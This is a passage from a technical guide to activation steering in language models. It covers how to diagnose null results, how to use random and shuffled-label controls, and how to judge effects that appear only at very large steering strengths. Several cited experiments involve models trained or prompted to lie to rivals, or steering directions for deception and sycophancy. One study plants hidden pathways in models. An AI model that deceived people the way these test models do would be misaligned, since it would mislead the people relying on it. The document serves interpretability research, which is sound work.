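Trying another vector at the same site helps locate the problem. If it works at the same length, the layer, tokens and strength were adequate, and the null result concerns only the original vector. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) compared two vectors in Qwen 3.5 2B, matched by the length they added relative to the activation. One was the difference of means between two languages. The other was the principal component, a direction of greatest variation, that best separated the languages. The principal component switched English output to Chinese 24.5% of the time, against 11.2% for the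 difference of means, and Chinese output to English 47.5% of the time, against 25.2%. The difference of means did better in the comparisons described earlier, so a null result with either kind of vector is a reason to try the other.

### A worked diagnosis

The main steering sweeps in *The Truth Was Never Gone* include several null results with different causes. The sweeps used Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, and two probe directions for the secret bit. The ally direction came from a probe trained only on ally trials, and the mixed direction from one trained on both ally and rival trials. On rival trials, the mixed probe read the bit perfectly, while the ally probe ranked the trials backward in the later layers.

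The experiment steered two versions of the model at the last prompt token, where it chooses its answer. One version had learned to lie to rivals every time through training with rewards. The other had no such training and was instead prompted to deceive rivals, but it told them the truth in 21% of trials.

As described earlier, the first sweep of the mixed direction, at layer 32, stopped at 8.6% of the median residual norm. It had no effect on either version. The experimenters then extended the sweep sixteenfold, to about 1.37 times the norm, or 54 degrees.

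Steering had a modest effect on the instructed model, but only in trials where the bit was 1, because the model lied every time the bit was 0. When the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers rose from 37% at the most negative coefficient to 42% without steering and 52% at 0.69 of the norm, then fell to 43% at 1.37. The paper doesn't count this as successful steering, partly because of the drop at the largest coefficient. Such a drop is common, though, and the rise before it covers a wide range of strengths.

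The original null result in this model was therefore due at least partly to weak steering. If the response is linear up to 0.69 of the norm, a push of 8.6% should change only about 7 answers in 1,000. The rates in the first sweep varied by 12 in 1,000 from one coefficient to another, enough to hide an effect of that size.

In the reward-trained model, extending the range made almost no difference. The mixed direction produced no truthful answers at any positive coefficient and 2 in 1,000 at the most negative one. Without steering, the model gave no truthful answers, so negative coefficients could not have lowered the rate, but positive ones could have raised it. The ally direction did raise it at comparable strengths, so the null result within the tested range comes from the mixed direction itself, not from the site or too little strength.

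A direction that has no effect at one length might still have one at a greater length. In a reward-trained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the mixed direction had no effect at 1.09 times the norm, although the ally direction at that length made every answer truthful when the bit was 1. At about twice that length, the mixed direction made 57% of those answers truthful.

The ally direction also had a much larger effect than the mixed direction in the instructed Gemma model. Changing the steering strength from −0.69 to 0.69 of the norm at layer 32 raised the number of truthful answers from 81 to 432 with the ally direction, and from 185 to 264 with the mixed direction, out of 504 trials where the bit was 1.

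This gap is more surprising because the two directions overlap. Their cosine similarity was 0.603, so a push of 0.69 along the mixed direction also moves the activation by 0.41 of the norm along the ally direction. After normalization, the component along the ally direction is about 0.34, slightly larger than a push of 0.34 along the ally direction itself would leave. The mixed direction changed the rate by 16 percentage points between its negative and positive settings, and the ally direction changed it by 45, although the effects should have been similar if only this component mattered. The rest of the mixed direction seems to counteract the part it shares with the ally direction.

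The experiment repeated the comparison at five layers. For trials where the bit was 1, the table gives the percentage-point difference in truthful answers between a positive and a negative push of the same size.

| Layer | Cosine between directions | Mixed direction | Ally direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.996 | Similar to ally | Similar to mixed |
| 16 | 0.986 | Similar to ally | Similar to mixed |
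| 24 | 0.773 | 43 at 0.46 of the norm, 100 from 0.92 | 98 at 0.46 of the norm, 100 from 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.603 | 13 at 0.34 of the norm | 45 at 0.34 of the norm |
| 40 | 0.540 | At most 0.4 | At most 3.6 |

At layer 24, the mixed direction had a weaker effect because the push was too small. At strengths of about 0.92 of the norm and above, a turn of at least 43 degrees, both directions completely controlled the answer. A positive push made the model answer 1 on every trial and a negative push made it answer 0, so it told the truth only when the answer happened to match the bit. A researcher would have found the two directions equal by testing only the largest strengths, and would have greatly underrated the mixed direction by testing only small ones.

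Weak steering probably doesn't explain the failure at layer 40. The median norm there was 860. If the sweep used the same coefficients as at layer 32, the largest was about 0.74 of the norm, which would turn the activation by 37 degrees, about as much as the push that changed hundreds of answers at layer 32. Since both directions failed, the choice of layer is a more likely cause. The model had to answer with one of two letters, using a code that changed on every trial. With two layers left, it may already have translated the bit into a letter, so steering along the bit's direction would have come too late. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

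Changing the task can also remove most of the effect at a site where steering worked before. When Gemma had to infer the bit instead of reading it in the prompt, the ally direction's largest effect at layer 32 was 8 points, compared with 77 in the original game, even at strengths up to 1.4 times the norm. The study's records are inconsistent about which version of the model was steered in the inference task, so the task may not be the only difference.

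### A perfect probe with a weak effect

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) compared several directions, all at the same length, in Llama 3.1 70B. They prompted the model to start each step of its work with a heading, such as one for reasoning or one for running code. At layer 45, they subtracted the average activation at the start of code headings from the average at the start of reasoning headings. Adding the resulting direction whenever the model was about to write a heading made it run code less often.

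They then rescaled four other directions to the same length and tested all five on 200 new math problems. The whitened difference of means divides out each coordinate's variation. The shuffled-label probe was trained on the same activations with the labels randomly reassigned. The second column shows how well each direction separated the two headings, where 1 is perfect.

| Direction | Reading score | Code runs per problem | Accuracy |
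|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.945 | 0.235 | 69.5% |
| Whitened difference of means | 0.961 | 0.405 | 69.0% |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 | 69.5% |
| Random vector | 0.614 | 1.680 | 74.0% |
| Shuffled-label probe | 0.631 | 1.755 | 73.5% |

The probe separated the headings perfectly, but the model still ran code five times as often with the probe's direction as with the difference of means. Among the three directions fitted to the real labels, the better a direction scored at reading, the less it controlled the model.

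The probe's direction did have some effect, however. With it, the model ran code about a quarter less often than with the random vector. The probe's direction was weaker at the one length tested, but a longer push might have suppressed code just as well. The table also has no row for the unsteered model, so the random vector's own effect is unknown.

### Large null results at uncertain strength

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into one step of a model's written reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. In Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe for following the error scored up to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Jia and Mu tested whether adding such a probe's direction at layer 21, with α from −10 to 10, would change the outcome, and reported a null result from 11,556 generated answers.

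On the 66 problems where the model had ignored the error, none of its answers turned wrong at any strength. On the 66 where it had followed the error, 88% to 97% of its answers stayed wrong, with no trend as strength changed. Random vectors gave the same results.

The direction had length 1, so whether these values of α were large or small depends on the norm of the residual. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a median norm of 83 at layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, and the strengths it reports imply a norm of about 466 at layer 32. If the norm at layer 21 in Jia and Mu's runs was between those values, an α of 10 was 2% to 12% of the norm and would have turned the residual by 1 to 7 degrees. The mixed direction also seemed to do nothing in the instructed model at about these strengths.

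More runs reduce the uncertainty about the effect of a small push, but they provide no evidence about a larger one. Jia and Mu also tested nine layers and two datasets, but only at α values of −5, 0 and 5, and mostly on problems where the model had ignored the error. The error rate on those problems started at zero, so they could detect only an increase.

They combine the results for ignored errors as 0 wrong answers in 726, which would rule out a rate above 0.41% if the answers were independent. But the answers come from the same 66 problems, each tested at 11 strengths. At any one strength, the data rule out only a rate above about 4%.

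Steering with eight directions at once, at α = −10, changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the error (24.6%), compared with at most 5% for a single direction. Jia and Mu take this as evidence of partial control. The larger effect may come from the extra directions or from the greater length of the combined steering vector. If each of eight perpendicular directions received the full α, the combined vector had length 28 instead of 10. Steering with eight random directions of the same total length, and with a single probe direction at α = 28, would separate the two explanations.

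The null result shows that small pushes along this direction don't change how Gemma handles an inserted error. It leaves open whether pushes of 20% to 80% of the norm would.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked reading and steering in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training each. Probes for the target variable scored at least 0.990 from the earliest point in every model. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point, adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding random vectors of the same length. In four of the other five, it pushed the model away from the answer. If chance effects follow a bell curve, about two of the 48 combinations would stand out even if the direction had no real effect.

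Xun measured the correct answer's logit minus its strongest competitor's. This margin can show a small effect before the answer changes. But at the first training point, the 12-billion-parameter model's own margins barely separated right answers from wrong ones (a score of 0.524), and steering can reveal little about how a model uses information for a task it can't yet do. By the end of training the score was 0.909, so the later null results are more informative.

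The strength of the pushes is harder to judge. The reported effects come from a push of length 1. In the largest model, the typical component of an activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so the same push was 26 times the typical component at the start and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that the response was flat at every strength tested, but without those strengths and the residual norms, readers can't tell how far the pushes turned the activations.

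Xun concludes that models use the direction less as they train, because the effect of the push divided by the natural component stays below 0.11%. This ratio isn't good evidence. It divides a change in logits by the length of the natural component in activation space, and that length grew 57-fold in the largest model while the push stayed at 1. The ratio would have fallen 57-fold even if the push had changed the logits as much as before.

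The raw effects support Xun's case better. In the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, the push changed the margin by only about 0.002. If the response is linear, even a push as long as the natural component would change the margin by 0.005, which would almost never alter an answer. So weak steering is unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the response grows abruptly at the edge of an activation plateau.

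### Strong effects of the wrong kind

A direction can also fail to control a behavior at strengths clearly large enough to affect the model. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. The probes worked about equally well in OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B. The researchers steered both models along the probe's direction, at strengths from 1 to 32 times the standard deviation of activations along it.

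In OLMo, steering raised or lowered the share of such events as intended. In Gemma, it had no clear effect up to 4 standard deviations. At 8, positive steering lowered the share by 12 percentage points and negative steering lowered it by 14, and most of the stories became incoherent. At 16 and 32, all of the stories were incoherent.

More strength wouldn't have helped in Gemma. The direction did affect the model, since a random vector of the same length left every story coherent and the probe's direction did not. A useful range may lie between 4 and 8 standard deviations, which the doubling steps skipped. The probe's direction may also have been poor for steering. Jung and colleagues divided the probe's weights by each coordinate's standard deviation, which can favor coordinates that barely vary. Gemma's activations had a standard deviation of only 0.045 along the resulting direction, compared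 with 1.69 in OLMo. A finer sweep would test the first possibility, and steering with a difference of means would test the second.

### What random vectors can rule out

If a random vector of the same length as the steering vector (a norm-matched control) has a much smaller effect, general damage from a push of that size is unlikely to explain the steering result. In Srivastav's language experiment, steering toward Chinese at layer 18 of the Qwen model made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering in the other direction cut the Chinese share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector cut it only to 86.6%.

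When neither the steering vector nor the random one has an effect, as in most of Xun's results and in Jia and Mu's single-direction tests, the control shows only that the steering vector is no better than a random one at that length. Xun treats the matched length as evidence that the strength was adequate, but both vectors may be too short.

Random vectors aren't neutral at large strengths. They can shift the behavior being measured, and in the sparse autoencoder experiments described earlier, they lengthened a Qwen model's activations about as much as a feature's vector did. The table shows, in percentage points, how the OLMo results depend on the baseline. Jung and colleagues used a single random vector, perpendicular to the probe's direction.

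| Comparison | 16 standard deviations | 32 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector, against no steering | −6.6 | −7.8 |
| Positive steering, against no steering | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Negative steering, against no steering | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Positive steering, against random vector | +23.7 | +33.9 |
| Negative steering, against random vector | −17.8 | −24.9 |

The negative effect looks larger than the positive one when both are compared with the unsteered model, but smaller when they are compared with steering by the random vector. The gap between positive and negative steering is the same with either baseline, 41.5 points at 16 standard deviations and 58.8 at 32, so it's the safer figure to report.

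One random vector is also too few for a comparison. If the steering vector is no different from a random one, it still has a 1/(m + 1) probability of having the largest effect when compared with m random vectors. That is one in two with a single random vector and one in five with four, the number Jia and Mu used. Lowering the probability to 5% takes 19. Each random vector needs its own run on the test prompts, so researchers tend to use few.

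Even if a direction has a larger effect than many random vectors, that is only weak evidence that the model uses it to represent the concept, because many directions with high gain would pass the same test, including some unrelated to the concept.

### Stricter controls

A shuffled-label control is somewhat stricter than a random vector. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels in the training data, builds a new vector by the same method, and scales it to the original vector's length. This removes only the information about the concept. The control is stricter because vectors built from real activations tend to lie along directions in which activations vary, and these may affect the output more than arbitrary directions do. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the shuffled-label probe had about as little effect as the random vector, so the method itself wasn't what suppressed the code.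 As with random vectors, one shuffle isn't enough, because some shuffles will partly match the true labels by chance.

An output-matched control vector disturbs the model as much as the steering vector does, instead of having the same length. The researcher measures how much the steering vector changes the model's predictions on unrelated text, then scales the control vector until it changes them equally. If the steering vector still produces more of the target behavior, its effect is specific to the concept. Sadeghi and Becker compared their directions this way.

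Output matching can require an extremely long vector when the control is random. In the earlier example with a high-gain direction, a random vector had to be 20 times as long as the steering vector to change the output equally. If the steering vector is 0.2 times the residual norm, the random one would be 4 times the norm and turn the activation by 76 degrees, so the two interventions would no longer be comparable. A vector for an unrelated concept, built by the same method, is usually a better control because it needs less rescaling. Even so, two vectors matched on one kind of text may change the output by different amounts on other text.

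These controls make a positive result more convincing, but a null result needs a positive control, which is a vector known to change the same behavior at the same site and length. The ally direction served this purpose at layer 32. If no such vector exists, the researcher can replace the whole activation with one from a prompt that produces the behavior. If that has no effect, steering at that site can't show whether the model uses the direction.

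### From the pattern to the next test

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| No change, largest turn a few degrees, text normal | Too little strength | Extend the sweep until the text degrades |
| No change, behavior near 0% or 100% before steering | Floor or ceiling | Measure log-odds, steer with both signs, and use prompts where the behavior is less certain |
| No overall change, but groups of prompts move in opposite directions | The vector favors one answer regardless of the prompt | Score each group separately |
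| No change, and the vector differs when estimated on new prompts | Poor estimate, or labels that fit more than one concept | Add data that separate the labels and build the vector again |
| No change with this vector, but another works at the same site and length | The vector, not the site or strength | Try a difference of means, and compare the two vectors' cosine similarity |
| No change with any vector at this layer, at strengths that work elsewhere | Wrong layer or tokens | Move to an earlier layer, or replace the whole activation |
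| Neither the steering vector nor random vectors do anything | Undetermined, often too little strength | Lengthen both until at least one has an effect |
| Steering and random vectors change the behavior equally | General disruption | Lower the strength and compare positive with negative steering |
| Both signs ruin the text, but random vectors of equal length don't | The direction affects something other than the target, or the sweep skipped the useful range | Use smaller steps and another way of building the vector |
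| No change up to the point where text breaks down, at several layers, with a stable vector and a working positive control | The model probably doesn't use this direction for this behavior | Ablate the direction and check that it is gone |

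## Judge an effect that appears only at very large strength

Some steering vectors change behavior only when they are many times longer than the natural difference between inputs with and without the concept. Controlling the output with such a vector doesn't show whether the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studies this problem by comparing a natural-sized edit with much larger vectors.

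### A natural-sized edit that redirects later computation

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a puzzle. The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, writes the state after each move, and then gives the final state. One part of the state depends only on which moves came before, while the rest is a hidden bit that also depends on their order. The puzzle had two versions, with different rules for updating this bit.

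The researchers made the edit at layer 12, at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit. They took the difference between the average activations for the two values of the bit, kept the part that lay in a 16-dimensional subspace, and added it to the residual stream. They left the written token unchanged. If the model computes from its internal value, it should apply the next move to the edited state.

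The researchers scored only cases where the edited and original states lead to different next bits. The model followed the edited state in 80% of cases in one version and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces. That control may be weak, because a random 16-dimensional subspace holds only about 7% of a vector's length. Unless they rescaled the random edits, those edits were far too short for a fair comparison.

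Two other tests are more convincing, because a vector that merely promoted one answer would fail both. In the first, the researchers kept the edited state but changed the next move, and the model's answer changed to match. The answer for the actual move beat the answer for the other move by 57 and 68 percentage points. In the second, they inserted an activation from a real run in which the opposite state had led to a different next bit. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases instead of copying the other run's outcome.

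A model trained only to give the final state stayed at chance after the same edit, even though a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at that token. Training the other model to write each state seems to have made it compute from the states it wrote.

### Vectors 77 and 26 times the natural difference

Shih and colleagues then studied ordinary word tasks. Qwen2.5 7B had to change verbs to the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B had to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples and a query. Shuffled prompts paired the examples with each other's answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task.

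They steered with a Function Vector. To build one, a researcher finds the attention heads whose outputs most raise the probability of the right answer in shuffled prompts, then averages those heads' outputs over correct prompts. They added this vector at the last token of each of 64 new shuffled prompts, after block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama, and measured how much the vector raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one.

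The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of replacing the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen block and every later block. The last four rows use vectors as long as the full-sized Function Vector.

| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, all remaining blocks | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct prompt's activation, one block | 0.014 | −0.015 |
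| Function Vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function Vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The prompt's own natural difference, lengthened | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference from other prompts, lengthened | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function Vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Qwen, the full-sized vectors were 211 long, 77 times the median natural difference of 2.74, and produced 54% of the reference effect. In Llama, they were 20 long, 26 times the median of 0.78, and produced 82%. Natural-sized steering and replacement at a single block did almost nothing.

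In Llama, only the task's own vector clearly helped. In Qwen, three other vectors built from real activations worked at least as well. One possible reason is that the shuffled examples mislead the model, so any vector that made Qwen rely on them less would make the right answer more likely, whichever task the vector came from.

Shih and colleagues chose the task, layer and strength for each model because steering was strong there, so their results don't show how often steering needs such long vectors. The difference between Qwen and Llama could also come from the task, layer or strength, since these all varied along with the model.

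The ratios of 77 and 26 depend heavily on where the researchers inserted the vectors. They chose early blocks, well before the heads that supplied the vectors, which are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama. Those heads hadn't yet run, so the natural difference at the last token was bound to be small.

The coefficients were 15 for Qwen and 10 for Llama, so the unscaled vectors had lengths of about 14 and 2, or 5.1 and 2.6 times the natural difference. Steering at the natural size therefore added only about a fifth of those heads' normal output in Qwen and two fifths in Llama. The ratios would probably be less extreme at a later block.

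### Four explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The push has to cross a threshold | Little effect up to some strength, then a steep rise |
| Only part of the vector acts (dilution) | The effective direction works at natural size when added alone |
| The natural signal is spread over layers and tokens | A natural-sized change fails at one site but works at many |
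| The vector biases the answer by another route | The effect doesn't follow changes in the task, and unrelated vectors may also work |

The results don't require a threshold, because they fit an effect that grows in proportion to the vector's length. In Qwen, dividing the full vector's effect (0.544) by the length ratio (77) gives 0.007, which is what natural-sized steering produced. In Llama, the same calculation (0.824 divided by 26) gives 0.032, within the 95% interval for the measured effect (−0.002 to 0.035). An activation plateau, however, would create a threshold. Judging by the norms given earlier for the instruction-tuned Llama model, steering probably turned the activation by only a few degrees at the natural size and by more than 50 degrees with the full vector. A sweep between the two sizes would better test whether the effect is proportional, especially because normalization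 limits what very long vectors can do.

### How much length dilution can explain

Let e be the direction the model responds to, and let the unit vector v have a cosine similarity of c with it. As noted earlier, adding αv moves the activation only cα along e, so moving it by a requires

α = a / c

At c = 0.25, the vector must be four times as long as a vector pointing along e to produce the same push along e. Its component perpendicular to e is then √(1 − c²)/c, or about 3.9, times as long as its component along e.

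Normalization raises the cost further. If the activation has norm r and is perpendicular to both e and v, its component along e after rescaling to length 1 is

cα / √(r² + α²)

This never exceeds c, however large α is. The table shows how long a vector with c = 0.25 must be to give the next layer the same component along e as a direct push. Lengths are fractions of the residual norm.

| Direct push along e | Length needed, ignoring normalization | Length needed, with normalization |
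|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | No length is enough |

Shih and colleagues also steered one version of the puzzle with a Function Vector, which produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases. The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.254 to the natural-sized edit and was 2.19 times as long. It therefore moved the activation 0.56 times as far along the edit's direction as the edit did, which may have been enough to flip one bit.

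With this vector, the activation was also 1.68 times as long as it was with the edit. The edit was natural in size but not small. These ratios put it at roughly 0.6 to 1 times the residual norm, depending on the vectors' directions relative to the activation.

Dilution can't easily explain the word tasks. If the Function Vector were a diluted copy of the natural difference, a 77-fold length would imply a cosine similarity of about 0.013, which is below the 0.017 typical of a random vector in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions. Replacing the activation at one block supplied the entire natural difference undiluted and had almost no effect. The vector could still be a diluted version of something the model computes in later layers.

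### A signal spread over layers and tokens

The failure of the one-block replacement is consistent with a signal that the model normally builds up over many layers. The success of the all-block replacement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes replacing the last token's activation after the final block. That activation alone determines the next-token scores, so replacing it reproduces the correct prompt's scores whatever happened in earlier layers. Replacing activations only in a range of middle blocks would be a better test.

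*Steer Like the LLM* offers more direct evidence. It trained vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt asking for a personality trait, and compared them when their output was as coherent as the prompted output. In three models, the average trait score was 49 to 57 when the vectors were applied at one layer and 84 to 96 when they were applied at every layer. Single-layer steering made activations at the steered layer less similar to the prompted ones than they were without steering, and the similarity improved only in later layers. So a vector can work without recreating the natural activation at the layer where it is added, even at ordinary strengths.

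Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, steered a model toward seven teaching moves, such as giving a hint. For all seven, adding vectors at 12 layers worked better than adding one vector at layer 20 with the same total length. But matching the total length made the single vector several times as long as each of the 12, which may have pushed it past its useful range. Layer 20 may also have been a poor choice, because removing the vectors at layers 6 to 12 hurt the results most. *First-Order Steering* (2026) found that steering at every layer helped some models but not others.

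A long vector can partly substitute for repeated steering because it stays in the residual stream. Shih and colleagues tested whether it has to stay there by subtracting it at a later block. With all 14 vectors they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited to subtract the vector until blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen or 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. The early layers hadn't turned the vector into a task signal that remained after the vector was removed.

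### Another route to the same answer

To test whether the vectors represented "the correct answer", Shih and colleagues had the models answer with one of two arbitrary labels and switched which label was correct. Without steering, Qwen's answers changed with the switch in 93% of cases and Llama's in 70%. In both models, one part of the steering effect favored the same label regardless of which was correct, and the part that did depend on which label was correct pointed slightly toward the wrong one.

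Making a vector very long also makes its minor components large enough to matter. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that 1% to 5% of the squared length of a difference-of-means vector typically lies along directions that reverse the behavior when used alone. A component with 1% of the squared length is a tenth as long as the whole vector, so in a vector 77 times as long as the natural difference, it would be 7.7 times as long as the natural difference. Components that make the intended answer more likely for unrelated reasons grow in the same way.

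A change of natural size can still work through a mechanism that normal inputs don't use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small circuit with three units, one of which is off for every normal input. Adding the exact difference of means to two inputs from class B made the circuit classify both as class A, but in one case only because the normally inactive unit switched on.

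In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted similar hidden pathways in four language models. An activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbors didn't reliably show which successful interventions had used a planted pathway. Interventions that had used one often produced activations closer to natural ones than the others did.

They then developed a test that limits later neurons to their normal ranges and measures how much of the decision survives. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside those ranges. These interventions included pushes of up to five times the difference of means, but none near 26 or 77 times. In the models with planted pathways, the test caught at most 2.6% of the successes that relied on unusual combinations of normal values, so a clean result isn't conclusive.

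### Natural-sized steering at five adjacent layers

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) provide evidence that steering doesn't always need such long vectors. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at five adjacent layers, each with its own vector. A coefficient of 1 added one natural difference at each layer.

They measured two effects. For the judgment score, the model read a steered transcript that lacked the behavior and answered whether the behavior was present. A score of 1 means that steering moved its answer as far as a real example would. For written behavior, another model rated 24 steered answers from 1 to 10 and also rated their coherence. The table gives results for difference-of-means vectors. The last two columns list results at coefficients of 0, 1 and 2, in that order.

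| Test | Judgment at 1 | Judgment at 2 | Written behavior | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, similar to training data | 0.30 | 1.53 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Deception, same answers in new scenarios | 0.00 | 0.05 | 2.1, 2.0, 2.9 | 5.1, 8.7, 7.0 |
| Deception, role-play | 0.13 | 0.35 | 6.7, 7.1, 6.7 | 6.3, 6.8, 4.1 |
| High stakes, similar to training data | 1.54 | 1.57 | 4.1, 5.9, 7.5 | 4.2, 5.2, 3.4 |
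| High stakes, real conversations | 0.72 | 1.34 | 1.7, 1.9, 2.4 | 6.2, 5.8, 3.9 |
| Sycophancy, similar to training data | −0.53 | 0.68 | 1.1, 9.7, 1.0 | 8.6, 2.9, 1.0 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | −0.92 | 0.40 | 1.0, 9.4, 1.0 | 8.2, 4.2, 1.0 |

Natural-sized steps clearly changed how the model judged whether a situation was high-stakes. They also made its own answers more urgent on prompts like those in the training data, but barely did so on real conversations. The effects for deception were small at a coefficient of 1.

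The sycophancy scores jumped at a coefficient of 1, but coherence fell sharply and the judgment score moved the wrong way. An incoherent answer that repeats the user's false claim could get a high sycophancy rating, so the jump is weak evidence that the direction controls sycophancy.

The total push was also larger than the coefficient suggests because, as with Zhou's fear vector, pushes at successive layers can add up, here to as many as five natural differences. That is still far less than 26 or 77, but the experiment steered every token of the text, while Shih and colleagues steered one token at one layer. The two results are therefore compatible if the natural signal is spread over layers and tokens.

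### What a successful intervention proves

| Claim | Evidence needed | Which interventions met it |
|---|---|---|
| The vector controls the output | The intended answer becomes more likely | The puzzle edit and both full-sized Function Vectors |
| The control is specific to this vector | Equally long vectors from other sources don't have the same effect | The Function Vector in Llama, but not in Qwen |
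| The model uses the edited value as a state | Changing the next operation changes the result as the task's rule requires | The puzzle edit |

An effect at very large strength can show that a direction can control the model's behavior, and good comparison vectors can show that the effect is specific to that direction. The effect can't by itself show that the model normally uses the direction. If a test at natural size covered only one layer and one token, finding no effect doesn't rule out that the model uses the direction.

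A researcher who finds an effect only at very large strength should measure the natural difference at the same layer and tokens, and report the steering vector's length as a multiple of it. The researcher should then try lengthening the natural difference itself, and also try natural-sized changes at several layers, reporting the total added. To show that the model uses a represented state, the researcher also needs a task in which that state has different consequences depending on what comes next. For example, an edit along a direction that represents a person's location should change the model's answers about the local language, currency and time zone, and each answer should fit the new place.
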